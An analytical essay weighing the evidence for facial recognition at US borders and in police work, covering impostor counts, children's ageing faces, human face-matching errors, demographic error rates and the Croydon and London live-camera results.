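The rule took effect on 26 December 2025. It allows the Department of Homeland Security to require a photo from every foreign traveller who enters or leaves, including children under 14 and people over 79, whom earlier rules exempted. It also removes the rule that limited trials of departure checks to 15 airports and seaports.

CBP estimated that its face comparison programmes would cost about $120 million a year from 2017 to 2029 and save about $50 million, for a net cost of $68 million to $70 million. The savings are in travellers' time, which CBP valued at $65.69 an hour for air passengers. In a 2021 study at departure gates, it found that taking and comparing a photo took 3.42 seconds on average, compared with its estimate of 35 seconds for fingerprints.

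These sums do not include the value of catching impostors. CBP describes better security as the main benefit and lists "perceived privacy loss" among the costs, but it does not give a dollar value for either. The value of stopping one person with a borrowed passport is hard to estimate. In such cases, regulators sometimes ask how large a benefit would have to be to cover the cost. With about 300 impostors a year and a net cost of $68 million, each catch would have to be worth about $225,000 if catching impostors were the only benefit.

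This figure is too high because catching false documents is not the only benefit. CBP also credits the checks on departure with helping to identify 444,552 people who had overstayed their visas and 12,669 who had entered without inspection. Those checks account for much of the cost. Since these people were already leaving, the benefit is mainly a more accurate record, which the government can use if they apply to return.

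CBP also argues that photographing young children will help combat trafficking, because officials can link a child's records to the same person's records as an adult. One commenter objected that the agency had produced no data to support this. In reply, CBP described adults who pose as the parents of unrelated children, and said that it had processed over 35 million children under 14 since fiscal year 2019, many without a parent. It gave no figure for trafficked children identified by face comparison. Comparing a girl's face with her passport photo can confirm her identity, but not whether the man with her is her father. The procedure is also least strict for the group CBP hopes to protect, because officers may override a mismatch for a child under 14.

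The programme also affects travellers' privacy beyond the few seconds at the booth. CBP deletes citizens' photos within 12 hours, but the department may keep those of foreign travellers for up to 75 years, and other agencies can get access to them. The rule allows photos for identification "or for other lawful purposes", a phrase that several commenters considered too vague. GAO audited the programme in 2020 and called on CBP to fix problems with privacy and system performance. CBP accepted the recommendations and says it has acted on all of them, partly by publishing where it compares faces and how to request a different check.

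The European Union's Entry/Exit System will soon provide a second set of figures. In operation since October 2025, it replaces passport stamps with a digital record for short-stay visitors from outside the Union. Border guards collect fingerprints as well as a facial image, so the system's total of identity frauds could include cases caught without facial recognition. The useful figure would be the number of frauds the face comparison exposed that neither the fingerprints nor the guard had already revealed.

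### Impostors who got through

The American counts come with the total number of checks, but they don't include how many impostors passed or how many of those caught would have been stopped by an officer without the system's help. Both numbers are needed to judge the system.

The Inspector General acknowledged that the audit leaves out impostors whom the software failed to flag and those it flagged but officers released after secondary inspection. The auditors also could not examine departures, because CBP kept no data on mismatches there. Vehicle lanes are another gap. Matt Davies, a senior CBP official, said in January 2026 that the agency could not yet photograph people in their cars at the land border, and that doing so with existing methods "would just shut down commerce" (Nextgov's *Biometrics are now a ‘bedrock’ of traveler identification, CBP official says*).

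CBP's internal estimate of its false acceptance rate is 0.02%, which may mean that the software accepts one impostor in 5,000. Such rates usually come from comparing people at random, but an impostor can borrow a passport from a sibling or buy one from someone who looks similar. The software probably accepts these impostors more often. The 39 airport cases can't be used to measure how often, because they include only impostors who were caught.

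CBP could estimate how many impostors it misses from the covert tests it already runs. If one tester in five got through, for example, the 39 impostors caught at airports would imply about ten missed. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how closely the testers resembled the passport owners, but CBP could vary the resemblance deliberately and publish the results. Sending a random sample of matched travellers for a second inspection would be far less efficient. If one traveller in a million was an undetected impostor, officers would have to inspect about a million people to find one.

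Fingerprints offer another way to count misses. CBP expects to take them about 16.6 million times a year, and for many visitors it can compare them with earlier prints, such as those from a visa application. It could report how often someone's face matched but the fingerprints belonged to another person. That would cost little and would not delay anyone.

The second missing number is how many of these impostors officers would have caught without the technology. CBP told the Inspector General that it had "dramatically improved" its ability to detect impostors compared with officers working unaided. This is plausible, because officers have only seconds to compare a stranger with a small photo, and experiments on passport officers show that they make many mistakes. But the running total can't confirm the claim, because it includes only impostors caught with the help of face comparison.

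CBP tried the pedestrian system at one location in 2018 and had it at 185 by the end of 2022. This gradual rollout would allow a comparison like the one suggested earlier for police units. It would use all the impostors that officers caught at each crossing by any method, which CBP presumably has on record.

### Deterrence and speed

Border officials can argue that counts of impostors caught leave out those who were deterred. CBP says the checks help to deter visa fraud as well as detect it, and a system that deterred every impostor would catch none. There is some sign that catches have slowed. When CBP reported a total of 1,450 impostors, it had caught about 1 for every 118,000 travellers checked. By the time it reported 1,600, it had checked about 52 million more travellers and caught only about 150 more impostors, or 1 in 350,000.

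Deterrence could produce this pattern, but so could the return of ordinary air travellers after the pandemic, since impostors are rare at airports. People with borrowed documents may also have switched to crossing by car. If advocates treat a rising count as proof of detection and a falling one as proof of deterrence, their claim cannot be tested. A better test would be whether officers catch more impostors in vehicle lanes near a pedestrian crossing after that crossing gets facial recognition.

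The argument from speed is stronger. Simplified Arrival, CBP's name for the airport process, spares officers from scanning most passports and taking most fingerprints, and CBP says this leaves more time to question travellers. Arriving air passengers save time on average, while departing passengers lose a few seconds each. Pedestrians at the land border lose about 15 seconds, although CBP attributes at least some of that delay to other changes in its inspections. Faster queues would be a good reason to use facial recognition at an airport even if the system caught no more impostors than officers did.

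### From a passport booth to a street

Supporters sometimes use the border results to defend facial recognition in general, as the Security Industry Association does in its flyer. The results do not support live scanning of streets, partly because officers on the street act when a face matches, whereas border officers act when it does not.

A stricter threshold therefore stops more honest travellers at the border but fewer innocent people on the street. CBP's match rate of at least 98% measures how often honest travellers get through the check, not how often a crowd scanner would pick out the wrong passer-by.

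Conditions at the border also suit facial recognition better than those on the street. A traveller stands still in good light and looks at the camera, and the software searches only the photos for one flight, perhaps 300. The Metropolitan Police's watchlist in Ilford contained 16,843 people. If the border system makes a mistake, the officer can examine the passport and use the fingerprint reader in the booth. A police officer who stops the wrong person on the street may have only that person's account to check, because many places don't require people to carry identification.

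CBP itself pointed to these differences when commenters called the programme surveillance. It replied that it compares faces only where an identity check already exists, with visible cameras, and does not use images from closed-circuit television. If these limits are what make the border system acceptable, its success does not justify a system that has none of them.

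## Laboratory tests on children, ageing faces and impostors

A border agency can't count the impostors who got past it, and police who search for a missing child without success can't tell whether the child was in the database. In a laboratory test, researchers know whether each pair of photos shows the same person, so they can count misses as well as false matches. But the photos they choose are usually better than the ones investigators have.

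### A photo at three and a photo at ten

A template describes a face at one moment. As a child's skull, jaw and soft tissue grow, templates made from new photos match the old one less closely. Lowering the match threshold to compensate is especially likely to produce false matches among young children, because they look more like one another than adults do.

Most programs also learned from adult faces. For *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition*, Deb, Nain and Jain (2017) retrained FaceNet, an open-source program trained on celebrities, on 3,294 photos of children. The share of same-child pairs it recognised rose from 44% to 58% at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. In their main test, on 919 other children, they combined the retrained FaceNet's scores with those of a commercial program. The combined scores for same-child pairs fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation for each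 year between the photos.

Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers (2024), in *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age*, used a newer open-source program, MagFace. They photographed 330 schoolchildren at six-month intervals, some of them for eight years. All results in the table are for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Test | Time between photos | Same-child pairs recognised |
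|---|---|---|
| Deb and colleagues (2017), ages 2–18 | 1 year | 90% |
| Deb and colleagues (2017), ages 2–18 | 3 years | 73% |
| Singh and colleagues, ages 3–18 | 2 years | 99% |
| Singh and colleagues, ages 3–18 | 4 years | 96% |
| Singh and colleagues, ages 3–18 | 6 years | 87% |
| Singh and colleagues, ages 3–18 | 8 years | 71% |
| Singh and colleagues, first photo at 3–5 | 6.5–8 years | 63% |

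The 63% figure is the closest available estimate for a child who disappears at three and is found at ten, but it is based on only 20 children. Singh and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 60% to 66%, but they give an equally narrow range for a group of four children, so the true uncertainty must be larger. Over the same interval, the figure was higher for children first photographed between 5.5 and 7 (80%) and about as low for those first photographed between 7.5 and 9 (66%). The length of the gap clearly matters, but the effect of the starting age is less certain.

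The test conditions were favourable. The children faced a good camera in even light, and the researchers discarded very blurry pictures. A false match rate of 1 in 1,000 is also far too loose for a large database. When Singh and colleagues allowed only a tenth as many false matches, the share of pairs recognised across all the gaps fell from 95% to 82%.

Results for the youngest children are much worse. Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers*, followed 30 children under three and tested four programs, and MagFace did best. With photos up to four months apart, again at 1 in 1,000, it matched 31% of pairs for babies first photographed before six months of age and 65% for children first photographed between two and a half and three. With photos 20 to 24 months apart, it matched 15% and 51%.

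Differences in the photos probably explain much of the gap between the 65% for toddlers and the 98% that Singh and colleagues found for three- to five-year-olds within two years. The toddlers were often moving or crying, while the schoolchildren posed. It would be surprising if faces became that much easier to recognise at the third birthday. A family's snapshots may be more like the toddlers' photos.

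The latest results for schoolchildren are better. In *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, Hossain and Schuckers (2026) retrained MagFace on real photos and 3,500 computer-generated faces, then tested it on children it had not seen. For photos taken three years apart, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common) fell from 2.49% to 0.98%. Retraining on real photos alone lowered it only to 1.83%. The test photos came from the same schools and the same kind of camera as the training photos, so the improvement may not carry over to family pictures. A police database would also need a much stricter threshold, which would make the program miss more children.

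### What age progression adds

Age progression usually means drawing an older version of a missing child's face. Deb, Aggarwal and Jain (2019), in *Finding Missing Children*, aged the template instead, so that the software could search with it directly. The simplest version of the idea is an addition:

Predicted template at 12 = child's template at 5 + (average template at 12 − average template at 5)

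This shifts every five-year-old's template in the same direction, although children grow differently. The full method therefore trains a small network on pairs of photos of the same child at two ages. The network takes the earlier template and both ages and predicts the later template. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted template and the real one.

Ageing the templates helped only modestly. The researchers searched with a photo of each child celebrity at their oldest, against a gallery of 149 photos of the children at their youngest. When the right child was always in the gallery, ageing the templates raised the success rate of CosFace, another open-source program, from 85% to 88%. The researchers then added thousands of searches for people who were not in the gallery, and set a threshold to reject them. CosFace's success rate dropped to 31%, and ageing the templates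 raised it only to 33%, well within the variation between test runs. FaceNet did slightly worse with ageing than without it.

The second test is much closer to a real search, because police don't know whether the child is in the database. For gaps of over ten years, with the right child always present, the paper reports that CosFace improved from 57% to 61%. A later version, *Child Face Age-Progression via Deep Feature Aging* (Deb, Aggarwal and Jain, 2020), reports an improvement from 61% to 66%. The FaceNet results differ far more between the versions, rising from 40% to 50% in the first and from 17% to 21% in the second, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

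The 2019 paper also tests its method on two real abductions. Carlina White disappeared from a New York hospital at 19 days old and was found at 23. The researchers hid her baby photo among 12,873 others and searched with her adult face. CosFace ranked the baby photo 3,069th, and ageing the templates brought it up to 268th. A detective might look through 268 faces, but in a database of 700,000 records, like Delhi's, the equivalent rank would be about 14,600th. For Richard Landers, abducted at five and found at 24, the right photo moved from 23rd to first, which would have been a useful lead. Neither recovery depended on such a search. White recognised herself in a photo on a missing children's website, and investigators traced Landers through Social Security records.

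### Passport officers and rare impostors

The case for software at borders rests partly on how badly people compare strangers' faces. According to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people are wrong up to 20% of the time, even with high-quality photos taken in similar light and poses. They spot fewer impostors under time pressure and towards the end of a long session.

Training and experience seem to help less than one would expect. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photos with the people in front of them and accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else. They did no better than students in a second test, and no better than the general public in a third. Some officers were very accurate, but length of service did not predict which ones. An agency would therefore probably gain more from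 selecting good face-matchers than from relying on experience.

In most such experiments, half the pairs are mismatches, but real impostors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatches when these made up half the pairs, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) found in *When experience does not promote expertise* that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake IDs.

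*You shall not pass* attributes the effect to people making more errors on whichever answer is rarer. It suggests that laboratory results therefore underestimate the errors at a real checkpoint, where, by its guess, under 1% of travellers carry a fake ID. US border officers catch about one impostor in every 139,000 travellers they check. No experiment comes near that figure, because a volunteer would have to judge hundreds of thousands of pairs to see a few impostors. Nobody knows whether the miss rate keeps climbing or levels off as impostors become rarer.

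The same effect could cause the opposite error in searches for missing children. A reviewer who looks through 50 candidates at a time, nearly all of them wrong, may become too ready to reject the right one.

### People and software compared

Software does not get tired, and a fixed threshold does not drift when impostors are rare. The accuracy figures also favour software. The passport officers accepted 14 in 100 impostors. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports tests of over 100 programs on visa photos. In one test, the pairs of different people shared a sex, an age group and a country of birth. With the threshold set to accept 1 in 10,000 of these pairs, the best program rejected 0.15% of genuine pairs and a middling one about 2%.

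The tasks differed in that the officers looked at live people, while the software compared two photos. Real impostors also look for a passport whose owner resembles them, partly because modern passports make it hard to insert a new photo, as *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* explains. But the software would do as badly as the officers only if these lookalikes fooled it 1,400 times as often as the strangers in the test did. That might happen with twins, but most impostors probably don't use a twin's passport. This gap, together with seven years of further development, makes the US border agency's claim that software improved its detection of impostors much more credible than the agency's running total does.

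The advantage shrinks when a person has to choose from the software's results. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, participants checked candidate lists that commercial software had produced from real passport applications. Untrained people made errors on over half the lists. Passport officers who checked about 60 lists a day did no better. The study concludes that benchmark scores for the software should be halved to estimate the accuracy of the whole system under those conditions.

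Checking a candidate list is harder than checking a passport because the software has already selected the strangers who look most like the person being searched for. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that showing people the software's result for a single pair can help them with rare impostors but can also bias them. An officer who trusts the software will also repeat its mistakes.

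### Morphed passport photos

Morphed photos are dangerous because one photo can match two people. One person can apply for a genuine passport with a photo that blends their face with someone else's, and both can then travel on it. In an idealised case, the templates of two strangers are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of zero. A template halfway between them is 45 degrees from each, which gives a similarity of 0.71. This is above the thresholds of 0.45 and 0.56 in Singh and colleagues' test, which were apparently on the same scale, so the photo would match both people. Real morphs fit this calculation less exactly.

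An ordinary false match rate doesn't measure the risk from morphed passport photos, because it is calculated from unaltered photos of different people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists a separate evaluation, FATE MORPH, for software that detects morphs. A detector can look for traces of blending in the passport photo alone, or compare that photo with a new one taken under supervision. With either method, if a passport office received a million honest applications and its detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to question 10,000 people. Taking every applicant's photo at the office would avoid most of the problem.

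### Abuse images, advertisements and CCTV stills

NIST has tested facial recognition software on real abuse images, which few other researchers can lawfully obtain. It began evaluating software on children's faces in such material in 2015, with money from the Department of Homeland Security, to help investigators identify victims and suspects. The 2019 test by Grother and colleagues used roughly 10,000 pictures of about 1,000 children, from infants to older teenagers, all from live investigations.

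With a false match rate of 1 in 100, the best program missed 30% of the pairs of abuse images showing the same child, and the middle-ranked program missed about 68%. On visa photos, the best program missed 0.36% of pairs, even with a threshold 100 times stricter. Good results on visa photos were also a poor predictor of results on abuse images, since two programs that each missed 0.12% of visa pairs missed 37% and 85% of the abuse pairs.

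Low resolution does not seem to be the main cause. The eyes were on average 70 pixels apart in the abuse images and 69 in the visa photos, and few of the abuse images were out of focus. But the children might be lying down or turned away, with hair or hands over their faces, and the two photos in some pairs may have been taken years apart. Several programs failed to produce a template from over half the pictures.

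These figures understate how well the technology would work for an investigator with several pictures of the same child. If each of three pictures had an independent 30% chance of a miss, the chance of missing all three would be under 3%. In practice the misses are not independent, because pictures from one series share the same angles and lighting. Still, Grother and colleagues say that the programs worked better in a simulated search, with several pictures of a child in the gallery, than the pair-by-pair results suggest. This supports the Canadian specialists' practice of searching many images of one victim.

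The 2019 results are old, and today's programs may do much better. Newer tests seem to concentrate on other kinds of photos. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE* (March 2026) lists categories for mugshots, visa photos, border photos and kiosk pictures. One category covers photos taken at least 12 years apart, but these are mugshots, and the mugshots in NIST's collection show adults.

None of these tests used sex advertisements. The closest substitute is a 2019 set of press-style photos of adults in varied poses. The best programs missed just under 3% of matching pairs in that set at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. A photo in an advertisement may be easier to match if the person faces the camera and harder if she wears heavy make-up, hides part of her face or uses a filter. A missing teenager's face may also have changed since her family's last photo.

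Results for security camera stills are harder to summarise because the images range from sharp pictures taken at a shop counter to faces of a few dozen pixels captured across a car park. The low error rates that vendors quote from NIST's mugshot searches don't apply to these stills, as NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warns.

### Differences by sex, age and skin colour

NIST publishes error rates for different groups of people, in tables last updated in March 2025. To measure false matches, it compares good-quality portraits of different people within each of 50 groups, defined by sex, age group and region of birth. Each program uses one threshold for all groups, set to give an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. The tables give the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's for each program, so buyers can choose one with smaller differences. NIST's 2019 study,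 described earlier, found that such ratios were often between 10 and 100.

If a group's false match rate were ten times the overall rate, a search of 100,000 photos from that group would return about 30 wrong people instead of three. At a border, the higher rate would also make it easier for an impostor from that group to use another member's passport.

False matches and false non-matches have different causes. According to NIST, false match rates differ between groups even in excellent photos, because some faces are anatomically similar and because developers may have trained the software on too few people from a group. False non-matches depend strongly on photography. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, bright lighting can overexpose fair skin, and an unadjusted camera will photograph very tall or short people at an angle. Young children at an adult-height booth would presumably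 have the same problem.

NIST's tables use region of birth, which is only a rough stand-in for skin colour. They are also a poor source on children, because the summary ratio for age compares people over 65 with those aged 20 to 35. *Identity Document to Selfie Face Matching Across Adolescence* (2019) compares eight programs, all much less accurate on children than on adults. Some researchers have therefore proposed separate thresholds for children at passport gates.

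Studies disagree on whether facial recognition is less accurate on girls or boys. The same paper cites a study in which every program was less accurate on girls. But Deb, Nain and Jain found that girls had higher scores and that boys' scores fell faster as they grew. The difference may depend on age, the program or the photos.

Errors can also hurt children outside police work. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and that staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Regulators found more false matches in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

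### From a correct match to a child found

A missing child's recovery through a face search depends on several steps, and a test of the software measures only one of them:

Chance of recovery through the search = chance that the child is in the database × chance that the software returns the right photo × chance that the reviewer picks it × chance that officers then find the child

The chance of success at each step assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose, using two invented figures, that 30% of the missing children have a photo in the database and that officers find 80% of those whom a reviewer correctly picks out. The laboratory results suggest that the software succeeds about 63% of the time after a gap of seven years and the reviewer about 50% of the time, although the reviewer's figure comes from passport applications. Officers would then find about 8% of the missing children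 (0.30 × 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.80).

The total would rise to about 11% if better software raised its share from 63% to 90%, to about 14% if reviewers picked the right face 90% of the time, and to about 15% if the share of children in the database doubled. Doubling that share might require police to collect photos of many more people, a drawback the calculation leaves out.

Accuracy tests cannot supply the first and last figures. A child who has never been arrested won't be in a custody database, and a child whom a trafficker keeps offline may not be in a database of photos scraped from the web. Even a correct match may lead only to an old picture on an abandoned account. The harm from a wrong match depends on whether officers look for other evidence before they act, which they failed to do in some of the wrongful arrests.

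## Outcome studies and audits of police facial recognition

Accuracy tests do not show whether police with facial recognition prevent more crime or find more people. A few researchers have studied its effect on crime, and London's police have published results from fixed cameras in Croydon. Inspectors and regulators have also examined what police record about their searches. This work measures crime, arrests and compliance rather than how soon missing children return home, but it is the best available test of the broader claim that police use of facial recognition has proved worthwhile.

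### Violent crime in 268 American cities

The most ambitious study is *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), in which the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Police adopted the technology at different times in different cities, which allowed the researchers to use a method called difference-in-differences:

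Estimated effect = change in cities that adopted the technology − change over the same period in cities that had not

Suppose that homicides per 100,000 people fall from 10 to 8 in the adopting cities and from 10 to 9 in the others. Subtracting the second fall from the first leaves a fall of one, which the method attributes to the technology. The subtraction removes national trends and any lasting differences between cities.

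Johnson and colleagues found that facial recognition helped reduce felony violence and homicide without adding to over-policing or racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. Cities that adopted the technology earlier had greater reductions. The study is much better evidence than a list of solved cases because its averages include cities where the software did not help.

The method works only if violence in both groups of cities would have moved in parallel without the software. That is a strong assumption, since cities decide for themselves when to buy it. A police department that buys the software may install cameras, hire analysts or get a new chief at about the same time. If those changes reduced violence, researchers could mistakenly attribute the reduction to the software.

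Early adopters also appeared to prevent the most violence, which is puzzling because they spent much of the study period using software from before 2014, when neural networks made facial recognition far more accurate. The benefits may grow as detectives gain experience, but the weakness of the early software suggests that these cities may have differed in some other way.

When cities adopt facial recognition at different times, an ordinary regression partly compares late adopters with cities that already have the technology. If the technology's effect grows over time, those comparisons can distort the estimate or even reverse its sign. Economists have developed methods that avoid such comparisons, and researchers should use one of them to check any result that varies with the date of adoption.

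Adoption is also a crude measure of use. Detroit's police used facial recognition nine times in 2025 and 28 times in 2024, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. The 2025 figure was 91% lower than in 2023, which implies about 100 uses that year. A study that recorded only whether police had adopted the technology would treat all three years alike. Suppose a city has 10,000 violent crimes a year and 100 searches lead to 25 arrests. For the searches to reduce violence by 5%, each arrest would have to prevent 20 violent crimes. A few offenders commit that many, but the average offender surely doesn't.

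A large effect is easier to believe where police search often. London's Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches of the Police National Database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. A study that counted searches in each city would be more convincing than one based on the date of adoption.

### Smaller studies and a claim about speed

An earlier study by some of the same researchers is less favourable. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, by Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, compared 1,136 American cities in 2016, matched on their estimated likelihood of using the technology. It found that use of the technology was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people. Both studies may be right, because the later one follows cities over time and reports on arrests for violent offences, while the earlier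 one is a snapshot of arrests more generally. A snapshot is weaker evidence of cause, since cities that already had wide disparities may have been more likely to adopt the software. Still, the later study does not rule out wider disparities in arrests for theft or other lesser crimes.

*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an economics paper from the University of Virginia, also uses difference-in-differences and separately compares cities in Massachusetts. It includes results from one of the newer methods for staggered adoption. Taliaferro discusses a possible reason for statistically insignificant results, so at least some of the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

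In a University of Chicago thesis, Gao examined crime in Chicago after the police introduced facial recognition in 2013. Gao found that its use was correlated with less motor vehicle theft, but not with seven other types of crime, including homicide, robbery and sexual offences. The car theft result is weak evidence of a benefit, because with eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a one in three chance that at least one will look significant by luck. A small effect on the other crimes would be easy to miss in one city's figures, so those results are only weak evidence that there was none.

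Facial recognition's effect on the speed of identification may be easier to measure than its effect on crime. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identification took minutes with the software and about 14 days without it. That difference could matter greatly for a missing child. But the study compares only the time taken to get a name, and much of the 14 days was probably spent waiting for colleagues to look at a circulated picture.

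Cheshire Constabulary uses retrospective facial recognition within its crime management system to identify suspects in shoplifting and other thefts. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025) classes this practice as "Untested".

### The 10.5% fall in crime in Croydon

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition in Croydon, south London, from cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture instead of vans. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 24 operations, 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same months a year earlier, and offences against women and girls fell by 21%. Lindsey Chiswick, the force's lead on the technology, cited the fall as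 a reason it is "such a powerful tool".

Comparing the same months removes the effect of the seasons, but not of other changes between the two years, such as the number of officers on patrol, the shops in the high street or the trend across London. To account for those, the force would need a comparison area. If crime fell by 8% in similar town centres without the cameras, the best estimate of the cameras' effect would be a fall of about 2.5 percentage points. If it fell by 12% in those centres, Croydon might have done better without the cameras. The force's announcement gives no figure for any other area.

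The earlier year is also a poor baseline because Croydon probably already had live facial recognition then, from vans. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) reports that the pilot followed two years of temporary deployments. If vans were already in use, the 10.5% is some evidence about the effect of fixed cameras compared with vans, but very little about the effect of facial recognition compared with none.

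Crime also tends to fall in areas chosen because it was high, since an unusually bad year is often followed by a more normal one. The force picked Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, so crime there would have tended to fall even without facial recognition.

The percentage fall is hard to interpret without the number of crimes. A drop of 10.5% could easily be due to chance if the area had 300 crimes in the first period, but that would be unlikely if it had 3,000. The 21% fall calls for even more caution, because it covers fewer offences and the force singled it out as the biggest reduction of any category.

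The force switches the cameras on only during operations. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests take about 100 hours, so the cameras ran for roughly 2% of the six months. Most of any effect on crime must have come while they were off. This is possible, because offenders may have stayed away without knowing when the cameras were on, and arresting a few prolific shoplifters can noticeably reduce theft in one high street. The force says 61% of the offences behind the arrests took place in Croydon, which gives this explanation some support. It could test this by checking whether crime fell most in the offences for which it had arrested people.

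After three months the force had reported a 12% fall, according to HSToday's *12% Crime Reduction Following New Live Facial Recognition Pilot in UK*. If both figures cover the same area and crime was spread evenly over the earlier winter, the fall in the second three months was about 9%. The smaller fall could mean that the effect was wearing off, or it could be ordinary variation.

A full evaluation might answer many of these questions. The force had not released one when Statewatch's *England* (2026) reported on the pilot, and it told Statewatch that information would appear in an annual report around October 2026. There is little independent analysis. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) is a critical account based on Garbett's own tracking of deployments since the first trials ten years ago. Garbett is a Green Party member of the London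 Assembly and has a political position on the subject, just as the force has an operational one.

The result has already influenced policy. In *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, the Metropolitan Police said it would build on the pilot's success by putting static cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of the year. The expansion would suit the staggered rollout described earlier, with the order of hotspots drawn by lot.

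### What live deployments count

Live facial recognition deployments produce counts of faces scanned, alerts, correct alerts, people stopped and arrests. In London, between September 2024 and September 2025, the cameras scanned over three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Officers made 962 arrests, less than half the number of correct alerts.

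About one alert in 208 was false. For an officer deciding how far to trust an alert, this figure is more useful than the force's own rate per face scanned, though both rates are low. The BBC reports that police did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged.

Eight of the ten were Black. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the imbalance is hard to attribute to chance. If 30% of the people scanned were Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance less than once in 500 times. If half were Black, that would happen about once in 18 times. The force would need to estimate the ethnic make-up of the crowds it scans to settle the matter.

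More than half of the correct alerts did not end in an arrest. In some of these cases, officers probably checked whether the person was obeying court conditions and found that they were. Big Brother Watch used the force's report to argue that police were not mainly using the cameras to find people wanted for serious crimes.

The authorities already knew the names of most of the people arrested. Of the 962 arrested, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the force itself, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. Officers can also find a named person by visiting their home, watching the places they often go or waiting until they come to police attention again, so the benefit of the cameras depends on how long each person would otherwise have stayed free.

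The Croydon examples vary widely in how likely police were to find the person without facial recognition. One woman had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, so there is little reason to think police were about to find her. A man who failed to report to a police station in October 2025 was arrested in January, and police might well have found him soon anyway. The force must know when each person became wanted, and the median time from then to arrest would be far more informative than the average time between arrests.

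The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports over 1,400 arrests since the force began using the technology, with more than 1,000 people charged or cautioned. Charges and cautions are a better measure than arrests alone, although they don't show what the police would have achieved with the same officers and no cameras.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Arrests per 100,000 faces |
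|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024–September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 | about 32 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025–March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 | about 37 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | not given | 117 | about 5 |
| Holyhead port, three sessions in November 2025 | 3,571 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Essex figures come from the *Guardian*, as cited by Statewatch. London made about six times as many arrests per face scanned as Essex, perhaps because of longer watchlists, busier crime hotspots or a different match threshold. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, reports in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex later paused its live deployments after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

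Statewatch also reports 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026. That count can't be complete, because the force's two announcements imply 70 arrests in Croydon alone between January and March. It may cover only some deployments or some kinds of arrest.

The Holyhead figures come from *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a British government table. It lists the watchlist size, threshold, incorrect alerts and faces seen for each session, including sessions that found nobody. In the three sessions above, the cameras produced one correct alert. Officers stopped someone because of it but made no arrest.

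### Missing people in the statistics

The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) notes that retrospective searches can help identify missing or dead people. But neither the Croydon announcement nor the Holyhead table gives the number of missing people on a watchlist or the number found.

The layout of the statistics is part of the problem. Finding a missing girl doesn't usually lead to an arrest. In the Holyhead table, she would appear as one correct alert and one "positive intervention", just like an adult whom officers stopped and let go. Police who want credit for finding missing people could add columns for missing people on the watchlist, alerts for them and people confirmed safe. Zeros in all three columns would also be informative, since they might mean that police rarely use facial recognition to find missing people.

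### Matches and outcomes in retrospective searches

British police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp's summary of a November 2026 report by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police in England and Wales. POST gives 252,798 for 2024, so the number is still growing.

About 74% of the searches returned at least one possible match. The Scottish rate of about 2% is probably lower mainly because it counts only the leads left after a person has checked the possible matches.

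The results of Police Scotland's searches differed greatly by purpose. Its 3,813 searches of the Police National Database produced 57 positive matches or leads (1.5%), while its 193 searches of the Child Abuse Image Database produced 24 positive matches or verifications (12%). On these numbers, a search in a child abuse inquiry was about eight times as likely to produce a result. The combined Scottish rate hides this difference, which is some of the best evidence for using facial recognition in child protection.

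Unlike the Police National Database, the child abuse database keeps unmatched images and automatically compares them with new cases, so a search that fails today can succeed next year. But Police Scotland collects no data on outcomes, so even the 12% figure doesn't show how many children were helped.

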